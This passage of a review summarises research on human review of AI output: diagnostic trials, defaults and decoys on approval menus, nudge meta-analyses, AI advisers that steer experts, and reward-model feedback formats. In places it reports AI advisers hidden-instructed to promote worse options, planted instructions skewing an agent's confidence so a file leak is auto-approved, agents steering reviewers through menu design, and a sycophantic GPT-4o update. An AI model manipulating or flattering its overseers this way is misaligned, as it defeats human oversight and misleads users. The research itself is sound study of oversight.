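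The AI in the heart-sound trial failed, but the one Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* was usually right. They gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 with instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. In both groups, the AI then summarized where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticized each diagnosis.

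| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician answers first, then AI | 82% |
| AI answers first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the task that would affect a patient most directly. This makes sense if the AI is good, because people who stick to their own answers then reject good advice more often than bad.

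The trial also showed that an AI's analysis can be influenced by the reviewer's answer. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it had access to the clinicians' answers when they went first. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 14 times, compared with once in 29 matched cases where the AI went first. A reviewer may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI has partly repeated the reviewer's own answer. The software could prevent this by generating the AI's answer before the AI receives the reviewer's, and hiding it until the reviewer has committed to an answer.

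Neither medical trial shows a gain from committing first. Buçinca and colleagues' result could still hold in other conditions, most plausibly when an AI makes occasional errors that people can recognise and nobody has told them the AI is almost always right. Committing first may also have benefits that neither trial measured. Schlicker and colleagues point out that regular practice at independent diagnosis could help physicians keep their skills, though it would take some time.

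### Wrong advice and experience

A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, partly supports the idea that more experienced reviewers resist wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting findings. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

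| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to reach the correct rating, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only with a well-functioning AI would see no reason to prefer the experienced radiologists.

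In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, experience made no detectable difference. The measure of experience may have been too general, since only 11% of the participants worked in cardiology, whereas all of Dratsch's were radiologists. An anaesthetist with twenty years of practice, for example, may have spent little of it listening for murmurs. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

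In Benk and Miller's word puzzle experiment, people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but an AI's recommendation lowered their threshold for declaring a theme present as much as it did for everyone else. If that also holds for radiologists, experts may catch more wrong suggestions because they see the abnormality more clearly, not because the AI sways them less. This comparison is speculative, since Benk and Miller tested members of the public with varying knowledge of puzzles.

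### Explanations and screens without a recommendation

An AI can also give reasons for its suggestion. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that language models can help a physician understand and verify a diagnosis by explaining in ordinary words why it seems likely. The benefit depends on whether the physician can use the explanation to find a mistake, and a fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis might make the mistake harder to see.

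In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it wrote before its answer, did not reduce the effect of biased advice. Physicians answered first alone, then after seeing the model's diagnosis, and a third time with the chain of thought also visible. When the model's response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The intervals around the estimates were very wide, with one running from about 7 to 6,900, so the study gives almost no information about the size of the effect. The diseases were also rare, so physicians may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the reasoning. Explanations could help more on familiar cases, or when the advice is right and the physician is inclined to ignore it.

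Benk and Miller compared explanations with a hypothesis-driven screen, which lets people explore the evidence without giving them a recommendation. The table shows the estimated change in threshold for each screen, compared with working without AI.

| What the AI provided | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
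| A recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09, not statistically significant |

The recommendation with an explanation shifted people's thresholds the most. For example, someone with a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 1.16 (the baseline in Benk and Miller's model) would find about 25% of the themes that are present and wrongly report 5% of those that are not. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise these rates to about 37% and 9%.

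Adding tools to explore alternatives did little to undo the effect of a recommendation. Leaving the recommendation out did more, but took longer. People spent an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle on the hypothesis-driven screen and 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation, a difference that would add more than five hours to a queue of 1,000 cases. However, the sensitivity of people using the hypothesis-driven screen improved more between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles than any other group's did, so a longer experiment might have shown a benefit.

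People working alone on this task were very cautious about reporting a theme, so a push towards saying yes could sometimes be welcome. The danger is that the interface creates this push without anyone having chosen it.

### Choosing which cases a person should see

All of these experiments compare a few screens that researchers chose in advance. There are too many possible designs to test them all, since the software could show the AI's assessment only in some cases, make it less precise, or decide some cases without a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for finding the best of these designs from a single set of measurements.

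The method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability x that the answer is yes, and this probability must be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. The researchers show people these probabilities and measure V(x), the share of cases people get right after seeing x. They call V a sufficient statistic because it is all the designer needs to know about human behaviour. V already includes the effects of bias, laziness and private knowledge, so the designer doesn't need to measure them separately.

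If the software decides alone, it chooses the more likely answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The designer should automate a case when this probability is higher than V(x) and otherwise give it to a person. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this rule.

| AI's probability that a statement is true | Right if the software decides | Right if a person decides, V(x) | Better choice |
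|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | Person |
| 70% | 70% | 74% | Person |
| 90% | 90% | 84% | Software |

By the same numbers, it is better to show people the AI's exact probabilities than to blur them. A designer who worries that people stop thinking when they see a confident 90% might combine equal numbers of 50% and 90% cases under a single signal of 70%. People would then be right 74% of the time. If they saw the exact probabilities, they would be right in 70% of one group and 84% of the other, an average of 77%. Showing exact probabilities is better whenever V is convex, which means that it curves upward, but blurring would be better if V curved downward.

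The calculation relies on the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the rest of the policy. This assumption would fail if, for instance, reviewers who received only difficult cases became tired or suspicious and handled each case differently as a result.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in an online fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, they estimated V and found it was convex. They used V to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tried all five on participants in a second stage.

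| Policy | What the person sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides confident cases, a person decides the rest | The AI's probability | Best policy overall |
| Software decides confident cases, a person decides the rest | Nothing from the AI | No detectable difference from the best policy |
| A person decides everything | The AI's probability | Best policy without automation |
| A person decides everything | One of three signals: likely false, uncertain or likely true | No detectable difference from showing the exact probability |
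| A person decides everything | Nothing from the AI | Significantly worse than showing the probability |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured result, which supports the assumption, at least for a short task like this one. Dividing the cases between the software and people was more accurate than automating everything would have been. But once the software had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the uncertain ones added almost nothing, because a 50% estimate that a statement is true gives them little information.

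The study did not include commit-first designs, in which software could combine a person's initial judgment with the AI's. But Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate an ideal formula for combining the two could be, and the best policy in the table was nearly as accurate. Asking people to commit first would therefore have improved accuracy very little in their setting.

### Too much trust and too little

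The fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight and would have done better to follow it when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, since they responded to the AI's information about as much as they should have. The physicians in the heart-sound trial seem to have made the opposite mistake, losing confidence in their own answers and following an AI that was failing.

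The two results conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a reviewer is right 78% of the time alone and gives way to the AI in a quarter of their disagreements. On a yes-or-no question, their accuracy is then:

¾ × their own accuracy + ¼ × the AI's accuracy

This reviewer scores 81% with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and would do better to follow it every time. With an AI that is always wrong, the same reviewer scores 58.5% and would do better to ignore it. These scores are close to the physicians' averages in the first and last blocks. The same habits can therefore amount to too little trust or too much, depending on how good the AI is. Two averages cannot prove that the physicians behaved this way, but the example shows why studies tend to find reviewers too skeptical of an accurate AI and too trusting of a faulty one.

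To do better, a reviewer has to defer to the AI more often when it is likely to be right and less often when it is not. The fact-checkers saw a separate probability for each statement, which gave them some help with this. The physicians saw only "normal" or "abnormal" and a single accuracy figure that no longer applied by the end.

Showing probabilities would not have solved the physicians' problem unless somebody had kept those probabilities calibrated as the system broke down. An attack can also make reported confidence unreliable. If planted instructions can influence the assessment of an agent's request, as the vendor's note influenced the agent in the auditor's case, the software may report high confidence in the request that a person most needs to see. A system that automatically approves high-confidence requests would then send the file without asking anyone.

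## Experiments on defaults, order and recommended options

Suppose the agent with report.csv lets the reviewer choose between sending the file now, sending only the totals, and sending nothing. The agent or the interface's designer can still make the reviewer more likely to send the file now by preselecting that option, putting it at the top, marking it "recommended", listing a worse version beside it, or making the other two slower to choose.

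### How a menu steers without removing an answer

A default saves effort, can look like advice from whoever set it, and makes the other answers feel like departures from a settled choice. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% chose to become one. When the default was to be a donor, 82% kept it. With nothing preselected, 79% said yes. Switching took only a click, so effort can't explain much of the 40-point gap. The third group's answers suggest that many people who stayed non-donors under the first default would have agreed to donate if they had been required to choose.

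Position matters because people often read from the top and stop early. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an effectively random order. Papers at the top were about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. Many of the readers were economists choosing within their own field.

How options are grouped can also affect what people choose. *Meaningless Means #1* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2022) describes an experiment in which 750 people chose dinner from an imaginary restaurant's menu. Fewer picked a vegetarian dish when the menu put those dishes in a separate section. That section came last, so position alone might have explained the result, but a follow-up that varied the order still found a significant effect in the same direction.

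A marked recommendation gives the reviewer a reason to stop comparing options. It may also be useful information, if whoever made it knows more than the reviewer does. A label alone may have little effect. In a four-country study that Joe and colleagues also discuss, 15.5% of students chose a vegetarian dish when it was labelled "dish of the day" and 12.7% chose it when it was not. The researchers did not assign students at random, so even that small difference may have another cause. The experiments with AI advisers described below are much stronger tests, but the advisers in them also argued for their recommendations.

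A decoy is an option that almost nobody should choose but that makes a similar option look better. For example, an agent might ask a reviewer how to send data to an auditor. Sending only the totals would take the agent ten minutes and expose nothing confidential. Sending report.csv through an encrypted portal would be immediate but would show the auditor the raw rows. The decoy is a third option, sending report.csv by ordinary email, which is as fast as the portal but less secure. The portal is clearly better than email, whereas sending the totals is more confidential than email but slower. The decoy therefore gives the reviewer an easy reason to prefer the portal, although nothing about the portal or the totals has changed.

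Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) demonstrated the decoy effect with products such as cars and beer in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. Their result contradicts the Boltzmann model that robots use to interpret choices, in which an extra option can only take probability away from the others. An agent that uses this model to learn from a reviewer's clicks would therefore mistake a decoy's effect for the reviewer's real preference. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found in *The Limits of Attraction* that the effect mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the products or tried them instead of reading numbers. A review menu that lists each option's risk score and how long it takes looks more like the conditions in which decoys work.

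Making one option take more effort than another is the bluntest way to steer a choice. Beck and colleagues ran a good test of this on a review task, and found that people flagged fewer wrong figures when flagging required typing a correction. Outside offices, effort also seems to matter more than persuasion. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an earlier analysis of healthy eating, in which making healthy food easier to reach changed behaviour more than nutrition labels or attractive pictures did.

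### The dispute over effect sizes

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.83. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, an effect of this size means that about 63% choose an option when it is the default and 37% when the other one is. Results varied a lot, and some studies found no effect. Defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

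In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications on choice architecture of all kinds and reported an average effect size of 0.43. They noted some publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe. They reanalysed the data by averaging over several models of which results go unpublished, giving more weight to the models that fit best.

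| Kind of change | Average before correction | Average after correction (95% interval) | Evidence about the corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | Undecided |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | Strongly favours zero |
| Structure, such as defaults and effort | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | Undecided |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | Moderately favours zero |

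Maier and colleagues found no evidence of an average effect across all the studies, but they did not show that there is none, because the data fit a zero average about as well as a positive one. The title of their reanalysis is easy to misread on this point. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the corrected average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. The evidence is least settled for the category most relevant to a review menu. That category mixes defaults with other changes, so the reanalysis gives no separate corrected estimate for defaults to compare with Jachimowicz and colleagues' estimate.

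Some changes can have large effects even when the average effect is near zero. If nine changes to a menu do nothing and the tenth has an effect of 0.7, the average is 0.07, but a designer who used the tenth would change many decisions. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some nudges might work, because they found evidence of real variation between studies in every category.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) estimates the size of that variation. In Maier and colleagues' model, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), a second reanalysis, reports an average effect of −0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. If true effects follow a bell curve, as both models assume, roughly 6% exceed 0.5 in the first model and 15% in the second.

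The effects of nudges may not follow a bell curve. A bell curve is symmetrical, so one centred near zero implies that about as many nudges backfire as help, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. Under the models, this means that researchers left many negative results unpublished. Replication Index points out that the data fit another explanation equally well, in which most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. In that case, the average effect need not be near zero.

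Joe and colleagues doubt that any average is useful here. The largest "nudge" in the collection, with an effect of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta, and customers ate more. They prefer to ask what exactly someone plans to change, and they cite large effects of defaults on organ donation and on doctors' prescriptions of generic drugs. This seems the right approach for a review screen. The dispute is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises that a reminder or a new label will improve review, but it gives little reason to assume that a preselected Approve button is harmless.

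### When an AI favours one option

In an Anthropic study, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether an AI's preference influences experts' decisions. The 50 participants, who all practised causal inference (working out what causes what from data), made four analytical decisions before recommending whether a farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. One decision, for example, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and participants did not know it had been chosen at random.

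Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants chose the agent's side on the four decisions 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers chose decisions with two defensible answers and no known right one, so the agent's pick could be the best option only by luck, and the 86% measures the agent's influence rather than the participants' mistakes. Someone who sees little difference between two good methods loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. The study therefore cannot show how many bad suggestions the same experts would have caught.

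The agent's influence still mattered. Its lean on the final recommendation had an estimated effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, its leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If this result holds up, an Approve button at the end of a project comes too late, because earlier choices that look like ordinary technical steps have already settled the answer.

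Participants' explanations did not reveal the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation that requires written reasons as proof of independent judgment could end up with the AI's reasons under the reviewer's name. This is a serious weakness of free-form feedback, because a fluent paragraph looks like better evidence of thought than a click.

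KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press account of the study, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose otherwise. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. As limitations, KIberblick notes that the study used one task with synthetic data, that the participants were new to farming, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started.

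Assigning leans by coin flip may understate one danger, because it pushed different analysts in different directions. According to KIberblick, an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. In ordinary use, one model would push thousands of analysts the same way, and their agreement might look like independent confirmation.

In another experiment, some AI advisers argued against the best option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the study, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated four options in financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an AI adviser. One option was best under the scenario's conditions. Some advisers were neutral, while others had a hidden instruction to promote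 a worse option.

When people chose products such as trackers, the hidden instruction shifted their preferences towards inferior options by as much as 38 percentage points. For emotional problems, the largest shift was 20 points. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of people with a misaligned adviser still called it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those with the neutral one. Adding known manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect. The choices were hypothetical, and the adviser had a personality profile of the participant and at least ten turns of conversation, which allow far more persuasion than a "recommended" label does.

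People do not always accept what an AI proposes, however. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in three-person games. In one version, an AI that traded better than people drafted an offer, which the player could send, change or ignore. In another, the AI could act alone. The AI's offers created more value for the group than people's own did, but players often edited or ignored them and drifted back towards the trades people usually make. Only the version in which the AI could act alone significantly increased the group's total gains. Players still preferred the version with proposals, by 44% to 19%.

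The players may have resisted because they knew what each chip was worth to them and already had a trade in mind, while many of the analysts probably had no view when the agent made its recommendation. If so, a recommendation has the most influence when the reviewer has nothing to compare it with, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

No AI wrote a whole menu in any of these three experiments. Researchers supplied the options in the first two, and the AI wrote a single offer in the third. The experiments therefore do not measure the power to leave the reviewer's preferred option off the list, which is central to the setter model.

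### From shoppers to trained reviewers

Training does not seem to protect people from this influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which estate agents averaging seven to nine years' experience valued houses after seeing a listing price that the researchers had altered. The price swayed them as much as it did undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment. Similarly, the analysts did not mention the AI.

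Expertise helps people check AI output. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. But experts can also rely too much on their own judgement. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes radiologists who often overrode the predictions of CheXpert, software that reads chest X-rays. When they disagreed with it, they could only accept or reject its assessment, with no way to find out what in the X-ray had led to it.

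High stakes could weaken a default, because a reviewer who fears a leak has a strong reason to open the file. But the evidence on defaults comes mostly from choices where either answer is acceptable. A doctor who leaves a generic drug selected, for example, has little reason to object because it is usually equivalent to the alternative. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, concludes that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge is disclosed. A preselected Approve button should therefore matter least when a request is obviously dangerous and most when the reviewer is unsure, and a notice saying "this option is preselected" may not help much.

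Hossain and colleagues' reviewers had a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a threshold of about 0.2 on their fullest screen, where neither button was the default. A rough estimate of how much a default could matter assumes that it moves the threshold by the average effect that Jachimowicz and colleagues found and leaves sensitivity unchanged.

| Preselected answer | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
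| Approve | 64% | 7% |
| None | 76% | 14% |
| Reject | 85% | 22% |

The default would change the catch rate by 21 points without making reviewers better at telling good requests from bad. The true effect on reviewers might be much smaller, because 0.68 is an average over mostly consumer choices and publication bias may have inflated it.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns repeated choices. People choose a pension plan once or twice in a lifetime, while a reviewer may see the same preselected button a hundred times a day. Reviewers could learn to ignore the default if they keep finding errors in the requests, but they are more likely to learn to accept it by pressing Enter if nearly every request is fine. To find out which happens, an experiment would have to assign the default at random, plant errors in the queue, and follow the same reviewers over many sessions.

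### "None of these", random order and a second proposer

No published experiment appears to add "none of these" to an AI-written review menu and measure the catch rate. In theory, the option is useful because it lets a reviewer report that the right answer is missing. The nearest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues' game, in which players could always discard the AI's offer and write another. They did so, and the group gained less than it would have from the AI's offers. But the AI in that game was better than the players and had no hidden aim, so an escape option was more likely to do harm than it would be with a faulty or hostile proposer. The option will also be less useful if it opens a blank text box while the other answers take one click, because the extra effort will discourage people from choosing it.

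Researchers often randomise the order of options to keep position from distorting their results, as in the follow-up to the vegetarian menu experiment. There seems to be no test of whether this improves decisions on a review screen. Randomising would prevent the proposer from choosing which answer appears at the top, although a hurried reviewer could still pick whichever one does. It would also let an organisation use its logs to measure the effect of position. With three options in random order, each position should receive about a third of the choices, so if the top position received half, position was affecting decisions. However, people who are used to finding Reject in one place may click the wrong button if it moves, which is a good reason to keep the order of a two-button prompt fixed.

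Having a second source write some of the options also seems to be untested. KIberblick reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest a version that would take less work, in which the agent gives the best argument for each option or asks for the expert's view before offering its own, but they did not try either. The second source would have to differ from the first, because an agent that makes the same five choices in 91% of runs would probably write much the same options twice. A reviewer would therefore gain more from options written by a different model, or by a colleague who had not seen the first list.

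## Experiments on feedback formats used to train AI

In most of the experiments described so far, a reviewer's answer decided one case. When developers use people's answers to train a model, a single answer can affect how the model treats many other users. Experiments on training show how much a model learns from each feedback format.

### From an answer to a training signal

Suppose an agent drafts a cover email to an auditor. A reviewer could rate the draft 2 out of 5, choose a second draft over it, rewrite the email, or comment that it tells the auditor more than she needs to know.

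Ratings and comparisons usually feed a reward model, a second AI model that learns to predict how much people will like an output. The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. From ratings, the reward model learns to predict the number a person would give. Comparisons contain no such number, so developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model of choice with only two options:

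chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. A gap of 1 between two scores means people would prefer the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gaps have meaning, so a score of −14 could belong to a good output or a bad one.

A correction supplies a better output directly. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to use corrections. The developer can train the model to imitate the edited version, or treat it as the preferred output in a comparison with the original.

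Before a written comment can be used for training, another language model usually has to revise the draft in response or convert the comment into a score. Scheurer and colleagues (2022) trained a model on revisions it had made in response to written feedback. Wu and colleagues (2023) had people mark specific faults in specific parts of an answer and used these marks as separate rewards.

### Six formats in simulation

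*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six feedback formats on ten tasks: six with simulated bodies that learn to move, one with a robot arm and three with cars in traffic. Software, rather than people, gave the feedback. It had access to the true reward, meaning the points each task awards, and generated about 10,000 answers in each format. The answers were about recorded clips of up to 50 steps, taken from models at different stages of training.

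| Format | What the software supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip |
| Comparison | Which of two clips was better |
| Correction | A better clip by an expert model, from the same starting point |
| Demonstration | The expert's clip alone |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups was better |

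Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each feedback format, then used each reward model to train agents. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Agents trained with some formats matched the expert on three tasks, but on other tasks agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Comparisons, the usual format for training language models, had no particular advantage.

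The good results for descriptions are weak evidence for text boxes, because each "description" here was a precise number for a small group of nearly identical moments. A rating, by comparison, gave a whole clip one of ten values. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect from people. They also used the same number of answers for every format, although a person could compare two clips in seconds and might need minutes to demonstrate good driving.

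When the researchers added random errors to the feedback, reward models trained on descriptions were the most robust. The errors weakened the match with the true reward more for models trained on ratings and comparisons than for those trained on demonstrations, which matched it less well to begin with. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences between nearly identical clips. Real reviewers also make systematic errors, such as favouring confident answers, which random noise doesn't reproduce.

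Combining the formats had mixed results. Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single format on one running task, but no better than a typical format on a walking task. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen formats works better than combining all six.

A reward model that closely matched the true reward did not reliably produce a good agent, and some agents came close to the expert's level despite a poorly matched reward model. This is a reason to be cautious about the language-model studies below, which often report only how accurately a reward model picks the better answer.

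### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offers an unusually well-matched comparison of feedback formats using human reviewers. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of AI answers. They rated both answers on five-point scales, chose the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a reason. The researchers removed cases with too much disagreement, leaving 7,118 pairs. They trained reward models on different parts of this data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must identify the better of two answers.

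| What the reward model learned from | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Which answer was better | 91.5 |
| Which answer was better, and by how much | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with their strength | 93.7 |

Differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little, as long as training uses everything the reviewers recorded. However, the two formats capture somewhat different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, reviewers consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But a comparison alone cannot show that both answers were poor.

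Reviewers could choose "Neither response is valid" but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for differences. The researchers then excluded the "neither" answers from the training data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset, dropped a whole pair of responses if even one reviewer had chosen this option. The option therefore let reviewers avoid endorsing a bad answer, but their objections were not used to train the reward models.

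The written reasons did not help. Another kind of reward model scored 88.1 when the researchers trained it to write a reason before naming the better answer, and 90.0 when they trained it only on which answer had won. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and that reviewers wrote their reasons without much structure.

### Comments and marked passages

More recent studies got better results from comments by processing them first. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four reviewers read pairs of long answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, optionally added a comment, and chose the better answer. The list came from a pilot in which three other people explained their highlights in their own words, which is a sensible way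 to design a form because the options reflect reasons people actually gave.

The model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one. Each rewrite produced a comparison in which the new version was preferred to the old one. To test the trained models, four people made 263 comparisons between the models' answers to new questions. The table lists the models' scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess.

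| Training data | Number of comparisons | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Reviewers' choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| The original answer and its first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| The original answer and its final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1,303 | 1634 |

The last model's 169-point lead over the one trained on reviewers' choices means that people would prefer its answers about 73% of the time, with an interval of about 51% to 81%. The marked passages therefore probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. Having more comparisons was not the main reason, because training on a random 277 of the rewriting steps still produced a score of 1620. The models trained on rewrites also had an extra round of training, in which they imitated the finished answers, but that round alone brought no improvement.

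These reviewers mostly filled in a form. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead used a dataset of 40,821 prompts, each with two answers, in which reviewers had written a paragraph about every answer. A language model turned each paragraph into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a program "includes inline comments", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers then trained one reward model on these criteria and another on people's preferences between the same answers.

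| Test | Trained on preferences | Trained on criteria, with a suitable criterion for each part of the test | Trained on criteria, with "accuracy" as the criterion throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 78.5 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 | 70.9 |

For the middle column, the researchers gave the reward model the criterion that best fitted each part of the test. Without this help, its lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 points to 2. Much of the gain therefore came from specifying what to look for, although being able to do so is a real advantage of written criteria.

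Wang and colleagues also used the two kinds of feedback to train a chatbot. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult questions marked by an AI judge, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the criteria and to 47.5 with the preferences. However, only the reward model that used criteria reasoned step by step before scoring in this test, so the feedback format is just one possible reason for the difference.

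These results fit with the 2024 experiment in which written reasons failed. In that experiment, a reward model had to learn from fewer than 7,000 pairs to write like the reviewers. In *RLBFF*, people wrote freely, but another model reduced their prose to something like a completed form before training.

### When the reviewer does the rewriting

Reviewers who write comments need only identify problems, while those who edit must also fix them. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group comment on AI answers and another edit the answers to address the comments. Many of the early editors ignored the comments and made the changes they thought were needed. When the researchers inspected these disagreements, they found that the commenters were right much more often.

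Wang and colleagues suspect that editors avoided noticing problems that would take a lot of work to fix. Edits that ignored the comments shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while proper edits of the same answers lengthened them by 33. This fits their explanation, since deleting text is easier than writing it. It also agrees with Beck and colleagues' typing experiment and supports their suggestion that one person should find faults and another should fix them, though it doesn't prove that the editors overlooked errors to save effort.

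Edits are also hard to imitate because a human edit leaves most of the text unchanged, so a model can do fairly well in training by copying. The first editing model in *HelpSteer3* returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear problems. The researchers fixed this with further training on examples of good edits alongside bad or missing ones.

*Actionable Feedback* (2026), which examines clinicians' edits to medical notes drafted by AI, warns against assuming that every edit can serve as a correct answer for training. For example, a doctor might add a symptom that the patient mentioned after the recording stopped. The edit improves the note but doesn't correct an error by the AI, and a model trained to imitate it may learn to add symptoms it has no evidence for.

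### The thumbs-up and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chatbot users mostly give feedback by clicking a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI believes the signal probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

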